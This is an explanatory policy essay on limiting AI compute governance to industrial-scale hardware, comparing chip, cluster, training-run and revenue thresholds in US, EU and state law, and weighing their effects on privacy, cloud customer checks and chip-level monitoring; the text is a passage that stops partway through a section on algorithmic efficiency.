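# Limiting Compute Governance to Industrial-Scale AI and Exempting Ordinary Users

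## What the principle says and what it assumes

In compute governance, governments or others with authority control the hardware that AI depends on, or gather knowledge about it, in order to see, steer or restrict what developers build. One proposed limit is that the rules should cover only the very largest AI computing and exempt consumer hardware, small users and chips that do no AI work. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made this the first of five guardrails for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The nineteen co-authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. OpenAI trains the kind of models these rules would cover. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, four of the nineteen (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) called it healthy to suspect bias for that reason.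 They added that no co-author necessarily endorses every statement.

### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Its unit is the FLOP, an arithmetic operation such as an addition. Engineers measure a computing job in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. AI models need simple arithmetic on huge numbers of values at once, and an AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a data-centre processor specialised for that. Developers use fast connections to link thousands of these chips into a cluster that can work on one task.

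An AI model needs compute for training and for inference. During training, a computing cluster processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is the computing needed to produce an answer each time someone puts a question to the trained model.

Training a leading model is a single, enormous computing job. xAI needed about 500 trillion trillion operations to train Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in its guide *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would take some 400,000 years to do the same work. Training runs have since grown, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice as many as for Grok 4. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of that computation,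 but billions of answers add up, and Sastry and colleagues reckoned that most AI compute already went to inference (running trained models) when they wrote. Any one user still needs far less hardware than a developer. Making a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes an industrial plant, while running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and some small models run on a laptop.

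Training compute interests regulators because models trained with more of it have reliably performed better. Researchers describe this pattern with "scaling laws", and developers have acted on it by using more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

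### Why hardware gives regulators a hold

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. One is that large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and big modern sites have rows of outdoor cooling machinery that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI has used satellite images and public permits to track thirteen large American sites, which together held about 15% of the AI compute that customers had received by late 2025. However, Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often do not know who is using the chips inside a site.

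Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. By contrast, anyone who has a dataset, a published algorithm or a file of model weights can copy it at almost no cost. Exclusion is imperfect in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The middle estimate is roughly a third of China's total.

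Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Nobody has a comparable measure for talent. Lastly, the supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for etching chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the high-speed memory. Epoch AI attributes over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use to Nvidia's designs. The finished hardware is also geographically concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so two governments could in principle regulate most of it.

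The exemption has a practical motive as well as a liberal one, because all four properties weaken as the scale shrinks. Satellites can't see a gaming computer at home, no cloud company bills for its use, and the industry that makes ordinary chips is far less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues call compute "ungovernable" when regulators should leave it alone because controls on it would fail or do unwarranted collateral damage.

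A government could use control over large-scale compute in three ways. It could gain visibility, for instance by requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers (a know-your-customer check) and report very large jobs. It could change the allocation of compute, as public programmes do when they give academics time on machines that a university could not afford. And it could use compute for enforcement. One speculative design is a chip that connects at full speed to only a limited number of others, which would prevent buyers from building a giant cluster with it. The nineteen co-authors disagree considerably about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

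Much of this is control in advance, whereas most product regulation restricts harmful uses or makes someone pay for the damage. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use would come too late for the worst cases. Once a model exists, copies run on modest hardware, and theft or a careless release can spread them to places regulators can't monitor. Some harms would also spread far from the machine that caused them. If a model helped design a new pathogen, the design could circulate without the model, and no developer could compensate for the resulting harm.

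### The first guardrail

The same tools could expose private information and put great power in few hands, which is why the guardrails exist. Sastry and colleagues ask regulators to do five things:

- exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute
- adopt privacy-preserving practices and technologies
- keep compute controls for risks that justify action in advance
- revisit the controlled technologies and thresholds, at least once a year
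- build in substantive and procedural safeguards, such as limits on what an agency may ask for and a right of judicial review

The principle excludes the processors in phones, cars and office machines because of their purpose. It also excludes, because of scale, hardware that can do AI work but exists in modest quantities in any one place. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where one of the lead authors is based, gives the graphics chip in a PlayStation 5 and a small academic cluster as examples. It contrasts them with "industrial scale compute", meaning advanced AI chips in data centres the size of football fields that use as much electricity as a small town. Sastry and colleagues include this limit in their definition of compute governance, which does not mean control of all computing at all scales. Objections to government monitoring of laptops therefore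 don't apply to their proposal, provided that the limit holds.

They qualify the exemption. They would exclude consumer-scale compute and non-AI chips from "many of the mechanisms" they discuss, and consumer-grade hardware "as far as possible". When they consider an international registry of AI chips, they treat the exemption of small-scale consumers as an open question to settle first. They also warn that consumer hardware and worrying AI computing may become harder to separate. Their conclusion drops these qualifications and proposes limiting the mechanisms to AI chips, which is a different limit. A laboratory with eight H100s owns AI chips on a small scale, so a registry of every AI chip would fit the conclusion but violate the guardrail.

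Only a small share of hardware would remain in scope. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022, data-centre AI chips were under 1% of high-end chips (the 7-nanometre generation and finer) and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, though the percentage they give for the latter, 0.00026%, is about 1 in 385,000. The AI boom has since raised the share a lot, but it is still small. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* puts the number of generative-AI chips for 2026 at fewer than 20 million, compared with 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds sold in 2025. That is about 1 in 50,000, or 0.002% (Deloitte prints 0.2%, which is an arithmetic error).

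AI chips make up a much larger share of the industry by other measures. Deloitte expects them to bring in roughly half of the chip industry's revenue in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's most advanced logic production in 2025. A rule on AI chips would therefore affect a large part of the chip business, even though nearly all of the world's chips would fall outside it. The number of chips covered also doesn't show how many people a rule affects, because many customers may share one data centre.

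The exemption applies only to compute governance. A person who uses an AI model on a home computer to commit fraud is still liable for fraud, and Heim and colleagues think penalties after the fact are probably the right response to many misuses of AI. Government controls on other hardware for other reasons, such as those on radiation-hardened chips, would also remain in place.

The exemption depends on the amount of compute used, unlike the general relief that tax law often grants small businesses. The rules would cover a company with ten employees that rents a cluster for a frontier-sized training run, but not a bank with a hundred thousand employees and a few modest models. Good intentions don't exempt an organisation either. Where governments subsidise compute for universities and charities, Sastry and colleagues want oversight to continue, because badly supervised science funding has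 paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields.

### The argument in four premises

Sastry and colleagues argue for the exemption in several places but never lay the argument out in order, so the numbering below is a reconstruction.

1. The risks that justify control in advance come from a few models that need very large amounts of compute.
2. Regulators can tell that compute apart from ordinary computing with little intrusion.
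3. Rules confined to it leave individuals, universities and start-ups alone.
4. The exemption therefore removes most of the harm to liberty at little cost to safety.

The principle depends most on its claim about where the danger lies, which Sastry and colleagues present more as a condition than an assertion. They write that compute governance "seems most appropriate" where the risk comes from a small number of hugely compute-intensive general models. They grant that some narrow models might be dangerous with far less compute, and they leave those to other policies. If such models turn out to be common, or the other policies weak, the exemption will still spare small users, but the added risk will no longer be small.

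Industrial compute is easy to identify when comparing a data centre with a games console, but harder to separate from other computing inside a data centre. Most data centres run other work alongside AI, and an outsider needs the owner's help to tell them apart. Even AI chips are used only partly for frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third, and much of that served cloud customers or ran online recommendation systems. A rule based only on chips and buildings would cover a good deal of computing that trains no frontier model.

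Sastry and colleagues were confident that only large companies, and no consumers, university labs or start-ups, would operate at the scale that American policy then singled out in Executive Order 14110, since revoked. This is plainly right about consumers but not about every start-up, since xAI trained Grok 4 at that scale within about two years of its founding in 2023. A rule can also affect people it doesn't cover. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cap on chip production would raise prices and most hurt those who already struggle to afford compute. The promise to leave small users alone is therefore more likely to hold for reporting duties than for limits on supply.

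The claim that the exemption removes most of the harm to liberty is slightly stronger than its source supports. Sastry and colleagues say that it would avoid "some of the downsides" to privacy and concentration of power, while Heim and colleagues say that better targeting can address many of the concerns. The exemption may well do more for privacy than for concentration of power, because leaving small users out of a monitoring scheme protects their privacy directly but does not reduce an agency's authority over the largest clusters.

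## Where the line can be drawn: chips, clusters, training runs and companies

To exempt small users, a regulator has to decide who counts as small. Governments have tried four kinds of threshold, based on the processing power of a single chip, the size of a cluster, the compute used in one training run, and the revenue of the company behind the run. Some of these require more intrusive checks than others. Anyone can read a chip's processing power off a product sheet, but usually only the developer's own records show how much compute a training run used.

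### Chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An AI chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same for both. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

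The test that matters for ordinary users comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which controls chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also has a density test, based on TPP divided by the chip's area, which the hardware journalist Jarred Walton describes as a way to stop buyers from building supercomputers out of many weaker data-centre parts. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the density test, so they are not controlled below 4,800. At or above that, they qualify for a licence exception. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the exporter may need an expedited licence or none at all, depending on the country and the buyer.

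The hard case is the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time. It does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,300, a tenth over the limit. Nvidia named it among the affected products in a filing to investors, alongside the H100, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* reported. Days later the government told Nvidia that the rule would apply at once to products "designed or marketed for datacenters". This order brought forward the date only for data-centre chips, and the restriction reached the RTX 4090 as originally scheduled, on 17 November 2023. Because the card was missing from the new list, Overclock3D's *RTX 4090 Unbanned* had taken the order as a reprieve, and TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* had done so more cautiously.

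The card still appears to exceed the performance limit. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. This affects an applicant's chances of getting a license but not the performance limit. A fixed limit also covers more consumer hardware every year. The RTX 5090, which Nvidia released in 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, and cheaper cards will eventually exceed the limit of 4,800 unless BIS raises it.

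The control does limited harm to individuals because it falls on exporters. Nobody in the United States needs permission to own or use an RTX 4090, although a gamer in China may be unable to buy one through ordinary channels. BIS also has a reason not to exempt such cards outright. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that two Chinese sources of Nvidia computing power are running short: chips rented abroad and cards that comply with the rules. The shortage of compliant cards suggests that they are useful for AI.

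BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are data-centre products unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, so a designer's word about a chip's purpose isn't enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule has narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer isn't on an approved list.

### Clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold for whole clusters. According to Sastry and colleagues, it covered clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, had links between chips faster than 100 gigabits per second, and were in a single data centre. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to reach 10^20.

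That conversion assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which the order did not specify. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 would reach the same line. The harder problem was that the cluster line applied only to machines in a single data centre. A company with 40,000 H100s at each of three linked sites would have fallen below the line at each site, even if it could train one model across all three.

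Until 19 November 2026, American export controls did not cover the rental of computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that selling access to computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre when the exporter knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those places. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one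 unit.

At 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or some 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That is about 130 times lower than the 2023 threshold, which comes to 1.6 billion TPP in 16-bit arithmetic. The executive order required reports from anyone with an enormous machine, whereas BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from training or running advanced models on American chips, and running a model takes far less hardware. An export control against a rival country isn't designed to spare that country's small firms, and this one may well cover a Chinese start-up.

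It might even cover several tiny start-ups. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If operators have to add their Chinese customers together, ten firms renting 80 H100s each would jointly cross the line, though none of them is close to industrial scale. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry consider commenting on how the aggregation would work.

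The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products. This exemption keeps a harmless use out of scope, but applying it is more intrusive than applying a limit based on chip counts alone, because someone has to find out what the customer is computing.

American chip rules once explicitly exempted small buyers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 that let each recipient import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

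### Training runs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The model's provider must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025. Whether to raise the threshold to 10^26 was in dispute in 2026.

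A line on training runs fits the principle better than a line on hardware, because it targets the models that might be dangerous and leaves out data centres that do other work. Its weakness is that there is no agreed standard for counting training compute, as the legal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^24 on the rest would therefore be over the Act's line, even though the usual count would put it under.

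A start-up that downloads an open-weight model someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it on a few chips, does not seem to be a "frontier developer" under SB 53. The definitions published by the California Department of Technology reserve that term for a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the start-up has not. The result might still look like the start-up's own frontier model, because SB 53 counts the original run together with later modifications. Under SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, a fine-tuned covered model would have counted as a new one only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

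The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. This is close to the annual review that Sastry and colleagues want. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can tell fairly well, because they plan a run's compute in advance. Verifying it from outside is harder, because someone who knows how many chips a company has still doesn't know how long it used them for one model.

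Some thresholds for training runs are much lower. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a weapon. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also used 10^23, as an indication that a model that generates text, images or video is "general-purpose" and so subject to the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which spares many academics whose training runs exceed that threshold.

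### Companies

SB 53 adds a revenue test, which defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury) and refrain from retaliating against staff who report dangers. Only large developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and run an anonymous channel for internal reports. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

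Revenue is easy to check, and counting affiliates prevents a large group from avoiding the heavier duties by giving its AI project to a subsidiary with no sales. But revenue has little to do with what a model can do. A company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and SB 53 would excuse it from publishing a framework. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales surge in January also doesn't count as large until the following January. This is the kind of small-business relief that the principle of exempting small-scale compute was supposed to avoid. It does limited damage in SB 53 because the compute threshold still determines which companies have duties, and revenue only affects how heavy those duties are.

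### What a training run costs

Sastry and colleagues supported their claim that only large companies would be affected with a cost estimate. They wrote that enough cloud computing for a 10^26 run would cost "no less than \$100 million". Their inputs are an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, 30% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves) and \$5.60 per chip-hour. The arithmetic is short:

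- One chip-hour yields 990 trillion × 0.30 × 3,600 seconds, or about 1.07 × 10^18 useful operations.
- A run of 2 × 10^25 operations, their figure for GPT-4, takes 18.7 million chip-hours and costs about $105 million.
- A run of 10^26 operations takes 93.5 million chip-hours and costs about $520 million.

They had estimated the cost of GPT-4 and applied that figure to a run five times as large. The statement is still true because it says "no less than", but the figure is a very loose lower bound. The mistake understates their own case, because the line they were defending was much further from small users than they said.

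Prices have fallen since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A run of 10^25 operations needs 9.35 million H100-hours, so it would cost between $26 million and $33 million, and a run of 10^26 would cost ten times that. Newer chips don't make it cheaper at current rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. That is about three and a half times the H100's October rental price for a little over twice the 16-bit speed, so the 10^25 run would cost about $39 million.

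These figures are rough. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut them by up to half, but failed runs, experiments, data and salaries would add a great deal.

### The lines in one unit

The table converts the lines to H100s. For limits on training runs, it gives the number of chips that would finish the run in 90 days at 30% utilisation. The last column gives the cost of renting that many chips for 90 days at $2.74 an hour each. The revenue test has no equivalent in chips.

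| Line | As written | H100s | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export limit on one chip | 4,800 TPP | 0.3 | $1,800 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models (revoked) | 10^23 FLOP | 43 | $260,000 |
| November 2026 rule, Chinese customers | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | $4.5 million |
| Diffusion Rule, small-buyer exception (rescinded) | 26,900,000 TPP a year | 1,700 | $10 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 4,300 | $26 million |
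| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 43,000 | $260 million |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | $600 million |

Individuals' computing falls far below every line except the one on single chips. An RTX 5090 does about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the mode normally used for training, which is half its peak speed. At 30% utilisation, it would take about 50,000 years to reach 10^26 operations and 5,000 years to reach 10^25. No plausible progress in gaming hardware will close that gap soon, so a regulator can promise to leave home users alone without inspecting anything they own.

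University laboratories would also fall below the thresholds in SB 53 and any revival of the 2023 cluster threshold. A single laboratory could not reach the European threshold either, though a national computing programme for academics could cross it by giving one project 4,300 H100s for three months. But a laboratory with eight H100s could reach 10^23 in about 16 months, and one that rented 43 could do so in three months for the price of a moderate research grant. Regulating biological models at that level would therefore mean regulating universities.

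Start-ups are the least protected. One with a large funding round could pay for a 10^25 FLOP training run, and the best-funded could pay for 10^26, as xAI did with Grok 4. A Chinese start-up would reach the November 2026 line by renting 760 H100s, at about $350,000 a week. If rental prices keep falling, more companies will be able to cross each of these lines even if legislatures leave them unchanged.

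## What the exemption does for privacy and civil liberties

People do so much through computers that a record of someone's computing can reveal their politics, health, work and private life. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and they see a risk for companies too. A frontier developer may let only a few employees know how much compute a training run used, because a rival could use that figure to work out what a similar model would cost. If a regulator also holds the figure, someone could steal it from the regulator. Authority over the largest clusters can also be abused. A company might capture the regulator and turn it against competitors, or a government might use its control of computing to suppress dissent.

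### What a cloud provider has to look at

The know-your-customer (KYC) check for cloud companies resembles the one banks use. Sastry and colleagues would apply it only to customers who buy very large amounts of AI computing directly. People who use a chatbot would not be checked, because the chatbot's developer, not the user, rents the chips.

The provider would need little new information. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what providers already know about their customers.

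| Data | Do providers already collect it? | What it helps to show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most compute a job can have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | The kind of job and its size | Yes, probably by slowing the job down |
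| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The kind of job and its size | Yes, probably by slowing the job down |
| Code, training data, settings | No | What the customer is building | Providers normally can't see it |

Providers can rule out nearly all customers using billing records alone. At 30% utilisation, eight H100s rented for a month can do about 6 × 10^21 operations, and a run of 10^26 needs about 16,000 times as many.

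For the few customers who rent enough chips, the provider has to tell a training run from other work. A big run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, produces regular patterns of traffic between them and has little contact with the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise such signs, and one classifier identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to a working data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves under controlled conditions. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. It would produce about five mistakes among 100 large customers but 50,000 among a million small ones, so it makes sense to filter by scale first.

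The records don't show what data a model learned from, which model a customer is running or whether a developer carried out a safety test. This limits how precisely a rule can target danger. For example, a provider can't tell from a bill whether a run falls under a special threshold for biological models. Heim and colleagues consider direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable. They see some promise in "confidential computing", in which a sealed part of the chip lets a customer prove one chosen fact without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully validated it for this purpose when they wrote. They also warn that detailed readings from individual machines could reveal something about a customer's data.

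How many users a KYC rule affects depends on how narrowly it is drafted. Sastry and colleagues cite the KYC provision in Executive Order 14110 as well targeted because it concerned foreigners who buy enough compute for a 10^26 run. But in early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed implementing rules that would also require American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. This broader requirement was meant to combat cyber attacks, but critics objected that it would do little against them and would harm privacy. Heim and colleagues left it out of their own scheme.

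### Small customers in large data centres

Small customers often use the same buildings as frontier developers, so inspecting or closing a whole site would affect them too. A provider can avoid this by acting on individual accounts, since it bills each customer separately and can cut off one account while the others keep running. Heim and colleagues rate this kind of cutoff as highly feasible.

Evasion complicates this. Instead of renting 43,000 H100s from one provider for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, a developer could rent 4,300 from each of ten providers, or all 43,000 from each provider in turn for nine days. Either way, each provider would count only 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues want providers to monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, which would expose a developer who rents from one provider after another. To detect a run split among providers at the same time,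 the providers have to combine their records, and a combined register is the kind of target for thieves that Sastry and colleagues worry about.

The register could still leave out small customers. A customer with 4,300 H100s is not small, and to make each share look like a university's 43 chips, a developer would need a thousand separate rentals, without the fast links that a large training run normally depends on. The intrusion begins when a provider suspects that many small accounts belong to one developer and has to compare names, payment cards and addresses across accounts that mostly belong to innocent customers.

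All of this assumes that dangerous models need big clusters. Kembery (2024) points out in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that if they don't, the customers of interest to regulators could include individuals. He considers asking people who rent more than a certain amount of computing on decentralised markets to give personal details or state their purpose, but he wants evidence of real added risk first.

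### Who controls the largest systems

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, thinks centralised control would itself be the danger. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper on frontier AI regulation whose lead author, Markus Anderljung, later co-wrote the 2024 report. Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model, a computer or a pen safe against every misuse. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff would still have the full model and could use it to build the next one faster. Anyone else who wants power would have a reason to steal the model or get into the bodies that control it. Howard writes that a licensing board would become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

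Howard also thinks that control could not stop at data centres, because gaming computers use the same sort of chips and their owners could link them over the internet to train a model. He quotes the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who calls policing personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", but replies that centralised control would require it. Sastry and colleagues would accept weaker control rather than search homes. They grant that linked gaming chips might one day train worrying models, and say that governments may then have to rely more on other tools. This answers Howard's objection for their own proposal, although a frightened government might choose differently.

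The exemption does not resolve Howard's worry about power, because it spares home users from inspection but gives them no access to the largest models and no say over them. Sastry and colleagues write that control over computation is "fairly widely distributed", but add in a footnote that the supply of AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated. The footnote matters more for frontier AI. A regulator would add public power to private power that is already in few hands, and it might restrain the companies or protect them from competition. Howard's argument is much stronger against licences, which give an agency a veto, than against reporting duties, which give it information.

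In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer called proposals for a worldwide AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". On the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023), he described authoritarian control over computation as a "very real" existential risk and powerful AI as a hypothetical one. In a draft book chapter, he responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calls for global surveillance of AI research. Identifying a few large cloud customers falls far short of such surveillance, but some mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss come closer, such as an international chip registry or a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run. Exempting small users would reduce the number of people a global regulator watches, but it would not limit what the regulator could order everyone else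 to do.

Sastry and colleagues propose legal safeguards in their last guardrail. These include judicial review and limits on an agency's requests, which they would put in statute where possible. They also suggest public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protections, an inspector general and a consumer advocate inside the regulator, and public reports.

The statutory limits probably do the most to prevent abuse, because an agency can't abuse a power it never had, though Sastry and colleagues also want some flexibility for a fast-changing technology. Judicial review can help a company that an agency has treated harshly. It is less useful when an agency has grown too friendly with the companies it oversees, since those companies have no reason to sue. Public reports could expose that, but they may have to omit much of what the public would need to know in order to protect companies' trade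 secrets.

### Monitoring built into chips

A cloud provider can use its billing records to identify small customers and exempt them. Monitoring built into chips is harder to limit to large users. The H100 in a university's eight-chip server is the same product as those in a giant cluster, so any monitor the manufacturer builds into the chip will be in both.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers a chip that checks its own computations for malicious use of a model. He sees one attraction in this, since developers of open-weight models could stop worrying about monitoring they cannot do. But he thinks the mechanism would be at least a "government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing on those chips. As a precedent, he cites the Chinese hackers who broke into American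 telephone networks, partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps. He also expects some users to move to an underground market.

If a government promised to query only chips in large clusters, small owners would have to rely on that promise, because the weakness would remain in their machines. Kembery draws on the philosopher Andrei Marmor's view that people violate your privacy when, without adequate justification, they change your surroundings in a way that greatly reduces your control over what you reveal. On that view, an unjustified monitor could do harm even when switched off.

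Other designs fit the exemption better. A cap on fast connections between chips would not disclose anyone's activity, and someone who owned eight chips would never notice it. Confidential computing lets the owner decide what the chip discloses. Ball's objection is therefore strong against chips that inspect their owners' work for a government, but weaker against other hardware features.

Congress has been considering a more modest measure, Representative Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act, which deals mainly with the location of exported chips. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on any covered chip before it is exported or transferred within a foreign country. The check need not be part of the chip, and a July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) also allowed on-site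 audits or an American company's certification that it still controlled its chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

Because the duty applies only to exported chips, these provisions cover small buyers abroad but not those in the United States. The 2025 text applies to "any" covered chip, so it would include a foreign university that imports eight as well as a company that imports 8,000. Manufacturers who built the check into their exports might also include it in the chips they sell at home, to avoid making two versions. Huizenga's later amendment, from the House Rules Committee (2026), starts with a study of ways to verify whether someone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip. Verifying access would be more intrusive than verifying location, because a chip's location doesn't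 reveal who is using it.

### A right to compute

The exemption protects small users by exempting them from particular rules. Montana instead created a general right through a law that the governor signed in April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest if it infringes rights to property and free expression. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model state laws, has its own version and argues that such laws move the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

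The Montana right has no upper limit on scale. Its definition of computational resources includes practically any hardware, software or network, so it protects a company with 100,000 AI chips as well as a student with a laptop. It therefore does not address Howard's worry about concentrated power, and it could obstruct the rules on frontier developers that the exemption is meant to allow. But it binds only state and local government and does not override federal law, so it would not stop a federal KYC rule or export control. It may not stop a state reporting duty either, because a company that must file reports can still own and use its chips.

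New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026. The text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* also based the right on the privacy clause of the state constitution, which would have made the right more useful against monitoring. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* records that the bill went to interim study and did not become law.

A small user can rely on a numerical exemption more easily than on a right to compute. She can see that eight chips are below the threshold, whereas invoking the right may require her to argue in court about whether a restriction is necessary. The right is broader, since it also applies to rules unrelated to AI. The two are compatible, and a state rule limited to industrial-scale compute would be more likely to pass Montana's test than one that covered everyone.

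## What can be done with computing below the line

The exemption adds little risk only if dangerous capabilities need more compute than small users have. That could stop being true in three ways. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Developers publish trained models, which run on far less hardware than was needed to train them. And people can pool chips at many small sites to train one model.

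### Better algorithms

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A capability that once took C₀ operations comes within reach of someone who can afford C operations after t years, where

t = ln(C₀ / C) / ln r

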